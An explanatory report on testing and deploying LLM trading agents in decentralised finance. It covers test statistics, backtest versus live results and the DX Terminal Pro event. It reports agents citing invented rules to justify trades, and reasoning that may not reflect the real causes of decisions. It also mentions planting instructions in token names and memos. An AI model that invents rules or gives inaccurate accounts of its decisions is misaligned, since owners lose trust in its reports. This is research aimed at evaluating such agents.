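# Risk management for AI agents that trade and manage liquidity in decentralised finance: what cannot be verified before deployment

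## Trading agents in decentralised finance and what a test can establish

In decentralised finance (DeFi), programs on a blockchain provide trading, lending and related services in place of a bank or broker. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding transactions in batches (blocks) and not removing them afterwards. DeFi held assets on the order of 100 billion dollars in early 2025, according to Mancino and Pennella's *A Systematization of Knowledge on DeFi Vaults* (2026).

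Since late 2024, developers have connected large language models to accounts on these ledgers. The model receives prices, holdings and the owner's instructions as text, and its answer becomes an order to buy or sell. This software is an agent, meaning a system in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, here including financial transactions. Before deployment, testing can establish part of how the agent will behave with real money, and code analysis can establish another part, but the rest remains unknown until the agent trades.

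### Contracts, pools and prices

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them by fixed rules. Anyone can call it by sending a transaction, and every computer in the network runs the same code and reaches the same result. Werner, Perez and colleagues (2021) explain in *SoK*, a survey of DeFi and its security, that transactions are atomic, meaning that either every step takes effect or none does. A transaction that fails partway "reverts", which leaves all balances unchanged apart from the fee the sender pays for the computation. A contract cannot start anything by itself, so if its rules call for action when a price falls, an outside party called a keeper has to send the transaction, usually for a reward.

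An automated market maker is a smart contract that uses a formula to quote prices from a pool of two or more assets. Liquidity providers deposit the assets and earn a share of the trading fees. The simplest formula keeps the product of two reserves constant. For example, ignoring fees, a pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens quotes 2,000 dollars per ether. If a trader buys 10 ether, 90 remain, so the dollar reserve must rise to about 222,222. The trader therefore pays about 2,222 dollars per ether, and the pool then quotes about 2,469. Slippage is the difference between the price a trader expects when deciding to trade and the price the trader gets. Here it is 11 per cent, caused entirely by the trader's own purchase.

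A contract that needs a price from outside the blockchain gets it from an oracle, a service that supplies such data. The contract cannot check the price, so its users depend on the provider's honesty or on payments that reward accurate reporting. *Safeguarding DeFi Smart Contracts against Oracle Deviations* (2024) traces wrong prices to both deliberate manipulation and unintended adjustments inside contracts. In either case, the contract may perform a harmful operation even though its code runs as written.

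A vault is a smart contract that holds a user's funds and lets an agent or manager act on them within set permissions. Some vaults serve one owner, while others pool many deposits and issue shares. If a pooled vault holds assets worth A and has issued S shares, a deposit of d buys d × S/A new shares. All holders then share gains and losses in proportion to their shares. Mancino and Pennella note that in many pooled vaults a curator chooses the strategies and risk settings while keepers trigger the trades, so depositors rely on people as well as code.

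### Collateral, leverage and liquidation

A DeFi lending contract has no information about its borrowers, so it requires collateral worth more than the loan. Liquidation is the forced closing of a borrowed or leveraged position whose collateral has become too small. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021) describes a mechanism in which an outside party repays the debt and takes the collateral, normally at a discount that makes the work worthwhile. Suppose a borrower has put up ether worth 150 dollars against a loan of 100 dollars, and the contract allows liquidation when the collateral is worth less than 125 dollars. A 17 per cent fall in the price of ether would trigger that condition, as would a false oracle price that showed such a fall.

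A perpetual future is a leveraged contract on an asset's price with no expiry date. The trader posts a deposit, called the margin, and takes a position several times larger. At ten times leverage, 1,000 dollars supports a position of 10,000, and a 10 per cent move against the trader wipes out the margin. The exchange closes the position somewhat before that point. Regular payments between buyers and sellers, called funding, keep the contract's price close to the asset's price. An agent with such a position can lose its stake by doing nothing during a sharp move. The agents in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) include a fleet that trades with this sort of leverage, mostly using simulated money.

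### Bots, agents and levels of autonomy

Automated trading is much older than language models. A fixed-rule bot might sell half its ether whenever the price drops below 1,800 dollars. The rule may lose money, but anyone can read it and predict what the bot will do, because the same input always gives the same order.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy, sell and pay, sets four conditions for an autonomous financial agent. It must run on one or more language models, keep a lasting state that includes assets or means of payment, plan and execute transactions without human approval of each one, and interact with outside systems such as blockchains and exchanges. The definition excludes fixed-rule bots, advisers that cannot trade, and "co-pilots" that wait for a person's confirmation.

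Some products sold as agents cannot make an on-chain trade. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) finds that ElizaOS, a popular open-source framework, provides trading only through optional plugins, which some deployed agents lack.

Mao and colleagues also grade agents by how much a human still does:

- At Level 0 (advisory), the agent analyses data and makes recommendations, and humans take every action.
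- At Level 1 (supervised), the agent can propose and execute pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and humans approve exceptions.
- At Level 2 (delegated), the agent executes a broad range of transactions within policy constraints, and humans review its work from time to time.
- At Level 3 (fully autonomous), the agent runs a portfolio with no human oversight of single transactions, and humans set only the goals and constraints.

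The scale measures human involvement rather than the sum at risk. A Level 3 agent whose vault holds $100 can do less damage than a Level 1 agent with high pre-approved limits.

The language model lets an agent act on an instruction such as "cut back if the news looks bad" without anyone translating it into a rule, but it also makes the agent less predictable. Most agents draw the model's words at random from a probability distribution, so the same situation can lead to a purchase on one run and no action on the next. One correct answer in a test is therefore weak evidence that the next answer will be correct.

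### One trade from instruction to settlement

*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which agents traded real ether. The event produced an unusually complete record of how an instruction becomes a trade. The agents sat between Levels 2 and 3 because owners set strategies and preferences, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades.

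Suppose an owner writes "buy this token when it dips" and moves a slider to ask for small trades. The system records both on the blockchain. The harness is everything around the model: the prompt, memory, tools, checks and the code that submits transactions. Several times an hour, it fetches the latest settings and combines them with prices and holdings in a prompt. Up to this point, the owner can stop the trade by pausing the agent or rewriting the strategy.

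The model then returns a single tool call to buy, sell or observe. The slider reaches the model only through the prompt, so it is a prompt-level control, an instruction or setting that the model receives as text and may misread or ignore. The model may also choose to observe, which makes no trade, but an owner who doubts the model's judgement can hardly count that choice as a safeguard.

If the model proposes a purchase, the harness checks it. It rejects a malformed answer, a token outside the permitted list, a purchase larger than the balance, or one above the owner's maximum size. These are hard limits, which code outside the model enforces and no model output can exceed. In a Level 1 system, a person could also refuse the trade at this point. The limits do not catch every error. Mao and colleagues point out that an agent can reason correctly and still encode the wrong transaction, for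 instance by using the wrong unit. If the intended purchase is 2 per cent of the balance but the model writes 20, and the maximum is 25, the order passes.

After the checks, software signs the transaction with a cryptographic key and submits it. Anyone who can use the key can do whatever it permits, so its permissions matter. In DX Terminal Pro, the agent's key could swap tokens but not withdraw them. The submitted transaction then waits to be included in a block. On many blockchains anyone can see waiting transactions, so a trader who spots a large purchase can carry out a sandwich attack by buying first, letting the purchase push the price up, and selling straight afterwards. The victim pays a higher price than expected, a loss known as slippage.

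Even then, the transaction can set a minimum amount that the buyer will accept, and the whole trade reverts if the pool would deliver less. In the pool of 100 ether above, a buyer with a slippage tolerance of 1 per cent would have lost only a small fee.

Once the network has included and confirmed the trade, it is final. Undoing it would require the network's participants to rewrite a ledger they have agreed not to rewrite, and no bank can reverse a mistaken payment. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, divides an agent's transaction into six stages (observe, reason, plan, authorise, execute, verify) and places the decisive controls at authorisation, before anything irreversible happens. Verification is still useful because a monitor can compare the result with the instruction and halt the agent before its next trade. If the settled trade was a mistake, the owner can only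 trade back at the pool's current price and pay a second fee.

### Three kinds of claim

Before deploying such an agent, an owner might ask whether it can empty the vault, how often it will misread an instruction, and whether it will survive the next market crash. Each question requires a different kind of evidence.

The first is a claim about code, and some claims about code can be proved because a contract is a finite text with exact rules of execution. An analyst can state a property, for example that no call from the agent's key can send funds to a stranger's address, and then try to prove mathematically that it holds for every possible input. The model's output is one of those inputs, so a proof holds however badly the model behaves. But the proof covers only the stated property, and it assumes that the surrounding contracts and the blockchain work as described. An audit, in which reviewers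 search the code for errors, gives weaker assurance. Werner and colleagues cite several audited protocols that later suffered serious exploits.

A proved limit also leaves room for many bad trades. Suppose code caps each purchase at 5 per cent of the remaining ether. Fourteen purchases at the cap would spend just over half of the initial holding, and an agent that acts every five minutes could make them in little more than an hour.

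Testers use sampling to study behaviour, such as how often the agent misreads an instruction, because no one knows how to prove that a large language model will follow the instruction "small trades" in every market. A tester can collect situations, run the agent on each, preferably many times, and count the failures. This gives a failure rate, with a margin of error, for the range of situations from which the tester drew the sample.

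No such range exists for next month's market. Barton and colleagues write that "the task distribution changes because participants adapt". Engineers routinely use past wind data to estimate the risks to a bridge, and publishing the bridge's design does not change the wind. But when a trading strategy makes money, other traders copy it or trade against it, and when an agent has an exploitable habit, someone has a reason to look for it. Running the agent through invented crashes and attacks is well worth the effort, but it provides evidence only about the ones the tester thought of.

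Werner and colleagues make a related distinction in DeFi security between technical and economic exploits. An exploit is technical if the attacker can carry it out almost instantly and a failed attempt costs nothing, as when the whole attack sits in one transaction that reverts unless it makes a profit. Flash loans, which require no collateral as long as the borrower repays within the same transaction, let people with little capital carry out such attacks. Economic exploits take time and put the attacker's money at risk. Whether they are profitable depends on prices and on what other people do, which can't be determined by reading the contract.

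### The arithmetic of a clean test

Sampling has a limit of its own, even before the market changes. Suppose a tester runs 3,000 independent decisions and sees no failure. If each decision fails with probability p, the chance of a clean test of n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

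because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons, for samples above 30, as a reminder that a complication nobody has seen yet may still occur. With 3,000 decisions the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent. An agent that goes on to make 6,000 decisions could then still fail about six times.

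Those sizes are realistic. Barton and colleagues replayed 3,000 scenarios before launch, and their longest-running agents went through more than 6,000 decision cycles. Their tests did reveal failures, unlike the hypothetical one here.

Six failures is an upper bound from the clean test and should not be treated as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cautions against using a 95 per cent bound to make further predictions and recommends a full probability distribution for the unknown rate. The prediction then depends on the distribution the tester starts with. If the tester begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the clean test implies about two failures in the next 6,000 decisions and a two-in-three chance of at least one. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, implies about one failure. To lower the upper bound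 to one expected failure in 6,000 decisions, the tester would need 18,000 clean decisions.

All of this assumes that the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that when a study reports no harm, one of the first things to check is how thoroughly it looked for harm. A trading test that checks only for malformed orders will pass an agent that invents a rule and then places well-formed orders based on it. If the checks catch half of all failures, the bound doubles to 0.2 per cent.

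Independence is also a hard condition to meet. Three thousand snapshots from the same two days of trading hold far less information than 3,000 drawn from different months. In operation, each decision also affects the next through the agent's holdings and memory. Barton and colleagues describe how a trading agent can invent an allocation rule, find it again in its own memory, and pay fees to follow it at every cycle. An average of six failures may therefore mean long periods without failure and then one error repeated for hours, which is much worse for a portfolio than six scattered errors.

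A test of a given size can reveal more if it records more than a pass or a fail for each query. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that a query produces the unwanted output and convert it into a score, −log(−log p). Among the ten highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly along a straight line. They extend this line to estimate how likely the worst query in a far larger deployment is to produce that output. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their estimates for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

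Jones and colleagues tested behaviour such as giving out instructions for dangerous chemicals, so their 86 per cent figure should not be applied to trading. Their method could be, by running the agent many times on each market snapshot and studying the snapshots on which it occasionally fails. But the forecasts, like the 3/n bound, assume that situations in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. Jones and colleagues treat a mismatch between the two as a separate problem from scale. They note that data from a small live trial can reduce the mismatch but does not address changes over time.

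Many things can cause this gap for a trading agent. Market conditions change regardless of what the agent does, and a sample from a calm month contains no crash. The agent's own orders also move prices. If the agent buys 10 ether in a replayed snapshot, the recorded price does not change. In the pool described earlier, the same purchase raises the quoted price from 2,000 dollars to 2,469, and the agent bases its next decision on the new price.

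Other agents add to the effect. Many run on similar models and receive the same prices, so they tend to reach the same conclusion at the same time. Mao and colleagues stress that limits on individual agents cannot prevent this herding, because the orders can together move the market even if each is within its permitted size.

An agent's failure rate in random tests does not show how often it will fail when an attacker can choose the situations it faces. Suppose one situation in a million makes the agent hand over its funds. A test of 3,000 random situations would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including it, and an owner might reasonably accept the risk if situations arose by chance. But an attacker who finds the trigger can present it deliberately, as often as the agent will read it. The channels for doing so are open to anyone. Mao and colleagues list token names, contract descriptions and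 transaction memos among the places where an attacker can plant instructions for a model.

Finally, the system that runs may differ from the one that was tested. Mancino and Pennella describe vaults whose operators can replace the contract's logic, or add and remove strategies, without moving the deposits to a new vault. A model provider can also update a model, and a developer can edit a prompt. Barton and colleagues froze the model, the prompt template and the checks throughout their event. They had good reason to, because moving one sentence nearer the top of the prompt had markedly changed their agents' reasoning in earlier tests. After an edit like that, the 3,000 clean decisions were made by a different agent, so n starts again at zero for the new one.

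## The same trading methods in backtest, paper trading and live trading

Before giving a trading agent real money, a developer can test it on past market data (a backtest) or at current market prices with simulated money (paper trading). In paper trading, nobody knows in advance how prices will move. Researchers have mostly relied on backtests. In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the same trading methods both ways and then used them in live trading. They traded on OKX, a centralised exchange that matches orders on its own computers, so only some of their results carry over to DeFi.

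### From 32 methods to four

Yu and colleagues began with 32 methods and ten large cryptocurrencies. Twenty-four methods used machine learning to forecast each coin's return from 52 indicators of past prices and volumes, and bought the coins with the highest forecasts. Two used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to decide how much ether to hold. The other six used language models. Qwen, for example, received recent prices, technical indicators, its current positions and up to five earlier decisions as text, and returned an order.

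The backtest used data from 2021 to 2023 for training and 2024 for choosing settings. Its results are for 2025 and include the exchange's fees. Yu and colleagues then ran 14 of the methods in paper trading from 4 June to 21 September 2026, and traded real money with four of those from 24 August to 21 September.

The ranking reversed in paper trading. Eight of the 14 methods used machine learning. All eight made money in the 2025 backtest, but their median return fell from 36.0 per cent in the backtest to −9.8 per cent in paper trading. The other six all lost money in the backtest and made money in paper trading. Yu and colleagues report that the median return of these six rose from −29.9 per cent to 13.2 per cent, although the individual returns they list give a backtest median of −30.9 per cent.

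Both the market and the trading environment changed between the two tests. To separate the effects of these changes, Yu and colleagues also ran the backtest on data from June to September 2026. The medians in the middle column below are calculated from their individual results.

| Median return, per cent | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, June–Sept 2026 | Paper trading, June–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
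| Eight machine-learning methods | 36.0 | −17.4 | −9.8 |
| Six other methods | −30.9 | 9.4 | 13.2 |
| Holding bitcoin | −7.6 | 30.4 | 30.4 |

The reversal already appears in the middle column, where orders are still simulated on recorded prices, so most of it came from the new period rather than the move to an exchange. Bitcoin fell in 2025 and rose by 30 per cent in the summer of 2026, and only three of the 14 methods beat Bitcoin in paper trading.

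Two of the language models, Qwen and DeepSeek, traded bitcoin at ten times leverage in the 2025 backtest but at two times leverage, with caps on each position, in paper trading. This makes their results even harder to compare. In the backtest, DeepSeek's account at one point fell 97 per cent from its peak. The smaller bets in paper trading may explain part of its recovery.

### One period, two results

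The last two columns cover the same days, so market changes can't explain the differences between them. A method's backtest and paper-trading returns differed by 6.25 percentage points on average. The largest gap was 26.42 points, for Qwen, which returned 11.35 per cent in the backtest and 37.77 per cent in paper trading. Ten of the 14 methods did better in paper trading, so the gaps can't simply be due to a cost that the backtest left out.

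Some of the difference may be chance, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on another run. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran the same models repeatedly on historical US share prices and found that two runs with different random seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average. But nine of the 14 methods use no language model, and their returns still differed by 4.7 points on average. The simulation software can also matter, since one strategy can produce materially different results in different backtest engines, according to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026).

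Yu and colleagues looked for a cause in how the exchange carried out the orders. They measured latency, which is the time between a decision and its execution, and price difference, which is the relative gap between the intended and actual price. They also measured order-value deviation, which is the gap between the intended and actual size of the trade as a share of the account. If an agent with 10,000 dollars orders 1,000 dollars' worth of ether and gets 990 dollars' worth, the deviation is 0.1 per cent.

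The machine-learning methods took 19 seconds on average to execute a decision, while the two agents with memory, FinMem and FinAgent, took almost nine minutes. The agents' price differences were also about five times as large. But latency, price difference and order-value deviation did not predict which methods would have a large gap in returns between backtest and paper trading. Their correlations with the gap were 0.05, −0.15 and 0.19 respectively, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Qwen had the smallest price difference of the 14 methods but the largest gap in returns.

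One likely reason is that a delay can help as well as hurt, since a buyer pays less if the price falls while the purchase is waiting. A small difference in one trade also changes the holdings given to the model for its next decision. That decision can then differ, and the two accounts diverge in ways that the average delay does not capture. The test was also weak, because with 14 methods a measured correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5.

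### Four weeks with real money

The four methods that traded real money were Qwen and three machine-learning methods, LSTM, TRA and XGBoost. Yu and colleagues report backtest, paper trading and live trading results for the same four weeks.

| Return, 24 August–21 September 2026, per cent | Backtest | Paper trading | Live trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −2.25 | −0.48 | −0.33 |
| TRA | −9.21 | −10.82 | −14.74 |
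| XGBoost | −3.60 | 0.34 | −0.79 |
| Qwen | 6.18 | 10.10 | 3.72 |
| Holding bitcoin | 11.63 | 11.63 | 11.63 |

The median live return was −0.56 per cent, compared with 11.63 per cent for holding bitcoin. The two larger fleets in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* also showed no ability to predict prices.

Three of the four methods did worse live than in paper trading. Yu and colleagues favour paper trading over backtesting as a guide to live results. Compared with the backtest, paper trading halved the average error in the Sharpe ratio, which relates return to risk, but it reduced the average error in return only from 3.2 points to 2.9. For Qwen, the backtest was closer to the live return than paper trading was.

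Execution got worse with real money. The average price difference for these four methods rose nearly sixfold from paper to live trading, while latency rose only from 39 to 47 seconds. The size of the live price difference is uncertain because the text gives it as 1.86 per cent and the table as 1.86 per mille (0.186 per cent). The smaller value is more plausible, since three of the four methods executed within 15 seconds and large coins rarely move by 2 per cent that quickly. Yu and colleagues call these differences a plausible source of the remaining gap between paper and live returns, but four methods are too few to test that.

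Many results that researchers describe as live trading would not reveal such a gap, because they come from paper trading at live prices. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 language models for 50 days on current prices and news, but simulated their portfolios and assumed that their trades would not move prices. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) calculates each agent's return from the daily price change alone, without trading costs.

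### Choosing the best of many

The eight machine-learning methods disappointed partly because the market changed and partly because Yu and colleagues had picked them for their strong 2025 results. The median return of all 24 machine-learning methods that year was 21.3 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent for the chosen eight. Strong results come from both skill and luck, and the luck does not carry over to the next period.

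The Sharpe ratio makes it possible to estimate how much luck to expect. It is a strategy's average return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. If N strategies have no skill at all, the best of them will still reach, on average, a Sharpe ratio of about

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Here V is the variance of the estimated Sharpe ratios, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) explains that a strategy's Sharpe ratio must exceed this value rather than zero, and that the value rises with N.

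For annual Sharpe ratios measured over one year, V is close to 1, so the formula gives an expected best ratio of about 2.1 for 32 independent strategies without skill. The best ratio in the 2025 backtest was 1.62. The 32 methods in that backtest were far from independent, since 24 of them used the same indicators. But even for ten independent strategies without skill, the expected best is about 1.6, roughly what the best method achieved.

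An agent can make this problem worse by running the search itself. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 compose 100 strategies for US shares and tested them on data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding the shares in equal amounts. From 2022 to 2025, a period not used in the search, its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, and it returned 4.7 per cent while holding the shares returned 40.8 per cent. Gencay's software had recorded every trial, so he could calculate the bar from the true number of attempts. The bar was 1.21, and the strategy's backtest had not cleared it by enough to be statistically convincing. An owner who sees only the winning backtest can't calculate the bar, because they don't know how many strategies the agent tried.

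Paper-trading results can be selected in the same way. Yu and colleagues chose the four live methods by their paper-trading results up to 23 August. If the paper-trading figures for the last four weeks come from the same accounts, the four had gained between 9 and 35 per cent by that date, and three of them were ahead of bitcoin. None of the four beat bitcoin in the next four weeks of paper trading.

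Four weeks of live trading is too short to show whether any of them has skill. Gencay points out that the t-statistic, which compares a result with its margin of error, grows as the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. The usual threshold for significance is about 2, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data. Even an excellent strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of 1, would have an expected t-statistic of only 0.3 after four weeks. The live results are therefore weak evidence against the four methods, and Qwen's small profit is equally weak evidence for it.

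### Models that remember the test period

A language model's training data may cover the test period. If the data show that a share price tripled in a certain year, the model can buy that share in a backtest without any forecasting skill.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in five trading systems built on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their returns on large US technology shares in two periods, one in 2021 and one in late 2024. The market rose by 13.8 per cent in the first and 13.4 per cent in the second, but the systems' returns were 50 to 72 per cent lower in the second.

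Two periods with the same overall market return can still differ in which shares lead, so a strategy that suits one may fail in the next. The machine-learning methods of Yu and colleagues had no language model that could have read about 2025, yet their returns collapsed in 2026. A second experiment by Li and colleagues provides better evidence. They altered or removed the news, prices and indicators given to the systems, and between 69 and 82 per cent of the predictions stayed the same, which is hard to explain if the systems were relying on those inputs.

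Wang tested memory more directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any market data, how individual US shares had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. The model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

It is difficult to make a model set this knowledge aside. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) examines whether a model's economic forecasts can be trusted for years it has read about, and finds that instructions to respect a historical cutoff did not prevent recall. Hiding the dates does not reliably solve the problem either. In the portfolio tests of *MemTrial* (2026), it did not remove the models' advantage in periods before their training cutoffs.

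Future information can also enter a backtest through the data. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells after bad news. It earned 0.32 per cent per trade when the software matched headlines to prices by calendar date, which let the rule trade at the closing price on news published that evening. With the correct publication times, it lost 0.07 per cent per trade. Correcting for the number of strategies tried does not catch such errors. Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns, and it passed the statistical test with a Sharpe ratio of about 35.

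A developer can avoid the memory problem by testing only on data from after the model's cutoff, but for a recent model that leaves a few months at most, so the result depends mostly on luck. Paper trading has the same drawback. In the study by Yu and colleagues, memory did not produce impressive backtests. Qwen lost 69 per cent and DeepSeek lost 43 per cent in the backtest of 2025, even though their training data may well have included information about that year.

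### What a blockchain adds

The effects of market change, selection and memory concern the choice of trades, so they apply to an agent in DeFi as much as to one on OKX. The execution figures are harder to apply to DeFi, because Yu and colleagues traded large coins on a busy exchange and do not state how much money the live accounts held. If the sums were small, the orders would hardly have moved prices.

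In a constant-product pool without fees, a buyer pays above the quoted price by a fraction equal to the amount spent divided by the pool's reserve of the currency spent. An agent that spends 2,000 dollars in a pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollars therefore pays 1 per cent above the quoted price. In a pool one-tenth that size, it pays 10 per cent above. Past prices alone would not show this cost, but a tester who knows the reserves can calculate it.

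The order of transactions is harder to simulate. Whoever assembles a block decides the order of its transactions, and traders can pay for an early place. Front-running means trading ahead of someone else's pending order to profit from it, and the sandwich attack is one form of it. Suppose an attacker sees the agent's pending 2,000-dollar purchase and first buys 10,000 dollars of ether in the larger pool. The agent then receives 0.898 ether instead of 0.990. The attacker then sells the ether for about 10,187 dollars, a profit of 187 dollars before fees, nearly all of it at the agent's expense.

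A slippage tolerance of 1 per cent would make the agent's purchase revert, but the attacker can reduce the first purchase to about 1,000 dollars, which raises the agent's price by just under 1 per cent and lets the trade go through. The tolerance limits the loss to about 20 dollars per trade, but the attacker can also use it to calculate how much to take.

A backtest contains no such attacker, because nobody in the recorded data was reacting to this agent's orders. Paper trading doesn't expose the agent to one either, because a simulated order never appears among the waiting transactions. The owner can send real orders through a private channel that hides them from other traders, but must then trust whoever runs the channel.

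Slow models make the tolerance harder to set. In live trading, Qwen took 151 seconds on average to go from decision to executed order. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so about twelve blocks would pass in that time. If the harness sets the minimum amount from the price at the time of the decision, a tight tolerance will make many trades fail. A loose tolerance lets more trades through but also lets an attacker take more. The harness can instead fetch a new quote just before it submits the order, but then the minimum doesn't protect the agent from price changes between the decision to buy and the new quote.

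## DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 agents trading real ether

Yu and colleagues tested agents that traded large-cap coins on a busy exchange, where other people's orders set the prices. In DX Terminal Pro, which ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026, only agents could make ordinary trades. The prices an agent saw therefore depended on what the other agents had just done, and a test that replayed past prices could not reproduce this dependence.

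In its announcement a week before the event, DXRG, the company that ran it, warned participants that agents might act unpredictably and that nobody could fully anticipate the outcome (DXRG, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about the event comes from the April paper by Barton and colleagues and its September follow-up, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, both written by the same seven people at DXRG. Anyone can check the trades on the blockchain, but the analysis of the agents' reasoning relies on the company's own records.

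### A closed market with twelve tokens

Each participant put ether into a vault on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum. The agents traded 12 memecoins in pools on Uniswap, an automated market maker. Memecoins are tokens with no earnings or practical use, and their prices depend on their popularity. Each swap cost 2.3 per cent, of which 2.0 went to the protocol and 0.3 to liquidity providers. Buying a token and selling it again therefore cost about 4.5 per cent even if its price had not moved.

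Every agent used the same language model, Qwen3-235B, and the same prompt template. The harness called each agent 12 to 15 times an hour. Over the three weeks it made 7.5 million calls, which led to about 300,000 on-chain actions, or one for every 25 calls.

Owners had five sliders, each from 1 to 5, for trading activity, risk, trade size, holding time and diversification. They could also write strategies in plain language, pause the agent or withdraw unspent ether. The vault contract prevented the agent from withdrawing their money.

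DXRG added a rule, which it called reaping, to eliminate tokens until only one remained. From the seventh day, the system periodically removed the token with the lowest market value and used the assets in its pool to buy the leading token. Holders of the eliminated token received a proportional payment from a reserve.

### How DXRG tested the agents

Barton and colleagues revised the prompt 24 times over about three weeks before launch. They used two main kinds of test. In the first, about 2,000 agents at a time traded repeatedly in a test environment. In the second, they replayed 3,000 saved situations, each with its own market data, holdings, strategy and slider settings, to compare two versions of the prompt on identical inputs.

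The replays used 60 samples for each slider level. If an agent trades in 10 per cent of 60 samples, the margin of error is almost 8 percentage points, so the replays can reveal only large errors. Repeated runs were also necessary because some failures develop only when an agent reads its own earlier decisions.

To find out why agents acted as they did, the team had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, label 4,900 samples of the agents' written reasoning. The labels record the reasons an agent gave, which may differ from what caused its decision. For example, a separate DXRG test called MEMEbench kept the market data the same and rotated the token names over 18,560 model calls. Models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, but their explanations still cited market data.

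The team also measured how often agents traded, how much of their ether they spent and whether higher slider settings produced more of the intended behaviour. These measures show whether an agent follows its instructions and uses its capital, but not whether its trades make money.

### Invented selling rules

In early tests, 57 per cent of decisions to sell cited a rule that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" or "Rule A". Barton and colleagues traced this to the prompt, which was written like a set of laws that the model extended in the same style, and to the agent's memory. The harness included the agent's recent decisions in the next prompt, and the model treated them as precedents, so an invented rule could last for many cycles.

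The team removed the law-like wording and told the model that earlier decisions were context and not binding. It also prohibited the model from inventing thresholds or named rules, and the final prompt lists examples such as a "zero-balance requirement" and "idle ETH urgency". After these changes, the share of selling decisions that cited an invented rule fell to 3 per cent.

That result may overstate the improvement. A model told not to name invented rules can stop mentioning them and still sell because of them, and labels based on its written reasoning would not show this.

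The problem returned in live trading. According to *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, invented rules accounted for 13.3 per cent of trades at first and 6.1 per cent three weeks later. They also appeared in 41 to 54 per cent of decisions to observe, with no lasting decline. The figures for live trades cover purchases as well as sales, so they are not directly comparable with the 3 per cent from testing. Still, an owner who had read only the test result would have expected the fault to be much rarer. DXRG left the prompt template unchanged during the event, so the fall from 13.3 to 6.1 per cent did not come from a further correction.

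### The position of the fee sentence

When one version of the prompt included the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" in its eighth paragraph, the agents mentioned fees in 3 per cent of the sampled reasoning. The next version moved that sentence to the first paragraph, and the agents mentioned fees in 74 per cent of the sampled reasoning, with the same model and market data.

Barton and colleagues conclude that the model gave too much weight to what it read first. The same revision also added numerical guidance on how often to trade, which may have contributed to the change. But that guidance did not concern fees, so it is unlikely to explain much of such a large change.

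The early fee warning also stopped agents from trading. They saw a price movement that might justify a purchase but declined because of the cost. Fees were the main reason for 32.5 per cent of decisions to observe rather than trade. The team moved the warning next to a statement that these tokens typically moved by 10 to 50 per cent a day, and that share then fell below 10 per cent.

Whether this was an improvement depends on the purpose of the test. The agents became more willing to trade actively, as their owners had asked. But prices could rise or fall by 10 to 50 per cent in a day, and an agent paid the fee either way. An agent that stayed out because of the 4.5 per cent round-trip cost was not obviously making a mistake.

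The order of instructions in the prompt caused another failure. The prompt told agents that an owner's high-priority strategy could override the general guidance on pacing, but this exception came after the guidance. In 68.6 per cent of decisions to observe, the guidance still blocked the agent. The team fixed this by putting the exception first.

These results matter for any prompt-level control because inserting a paragraph above a safety instruction can change its effect, even if the instruction's wording stays the same.

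### Soft numbers read as targets

The trading-activity slider was meant to make agents trade more at higher settings. For each setting, the team gave the model a minimum share of turns on which it should only observe. The team intended these minimums as loose guidance, but the model treated them as targets. Agents at level 5, the highest setting, traded on 8.3 per cent of turns, compared with 12.9 per cent at level 4 and 10.7 per cent at level 3.

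A limit on position size had a similar effect. Some agents read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold a third of their money in each of three tokens. When price changes made the shares unequal, these agents traded to even them out and paid the fee again.

Some agents also gave the time since their last trade as a reason to trade, although the interval between calls was only a technical setting. The team told the model not to follow a fixed rhythm and removed repeated observations from its memory that might suggest one.

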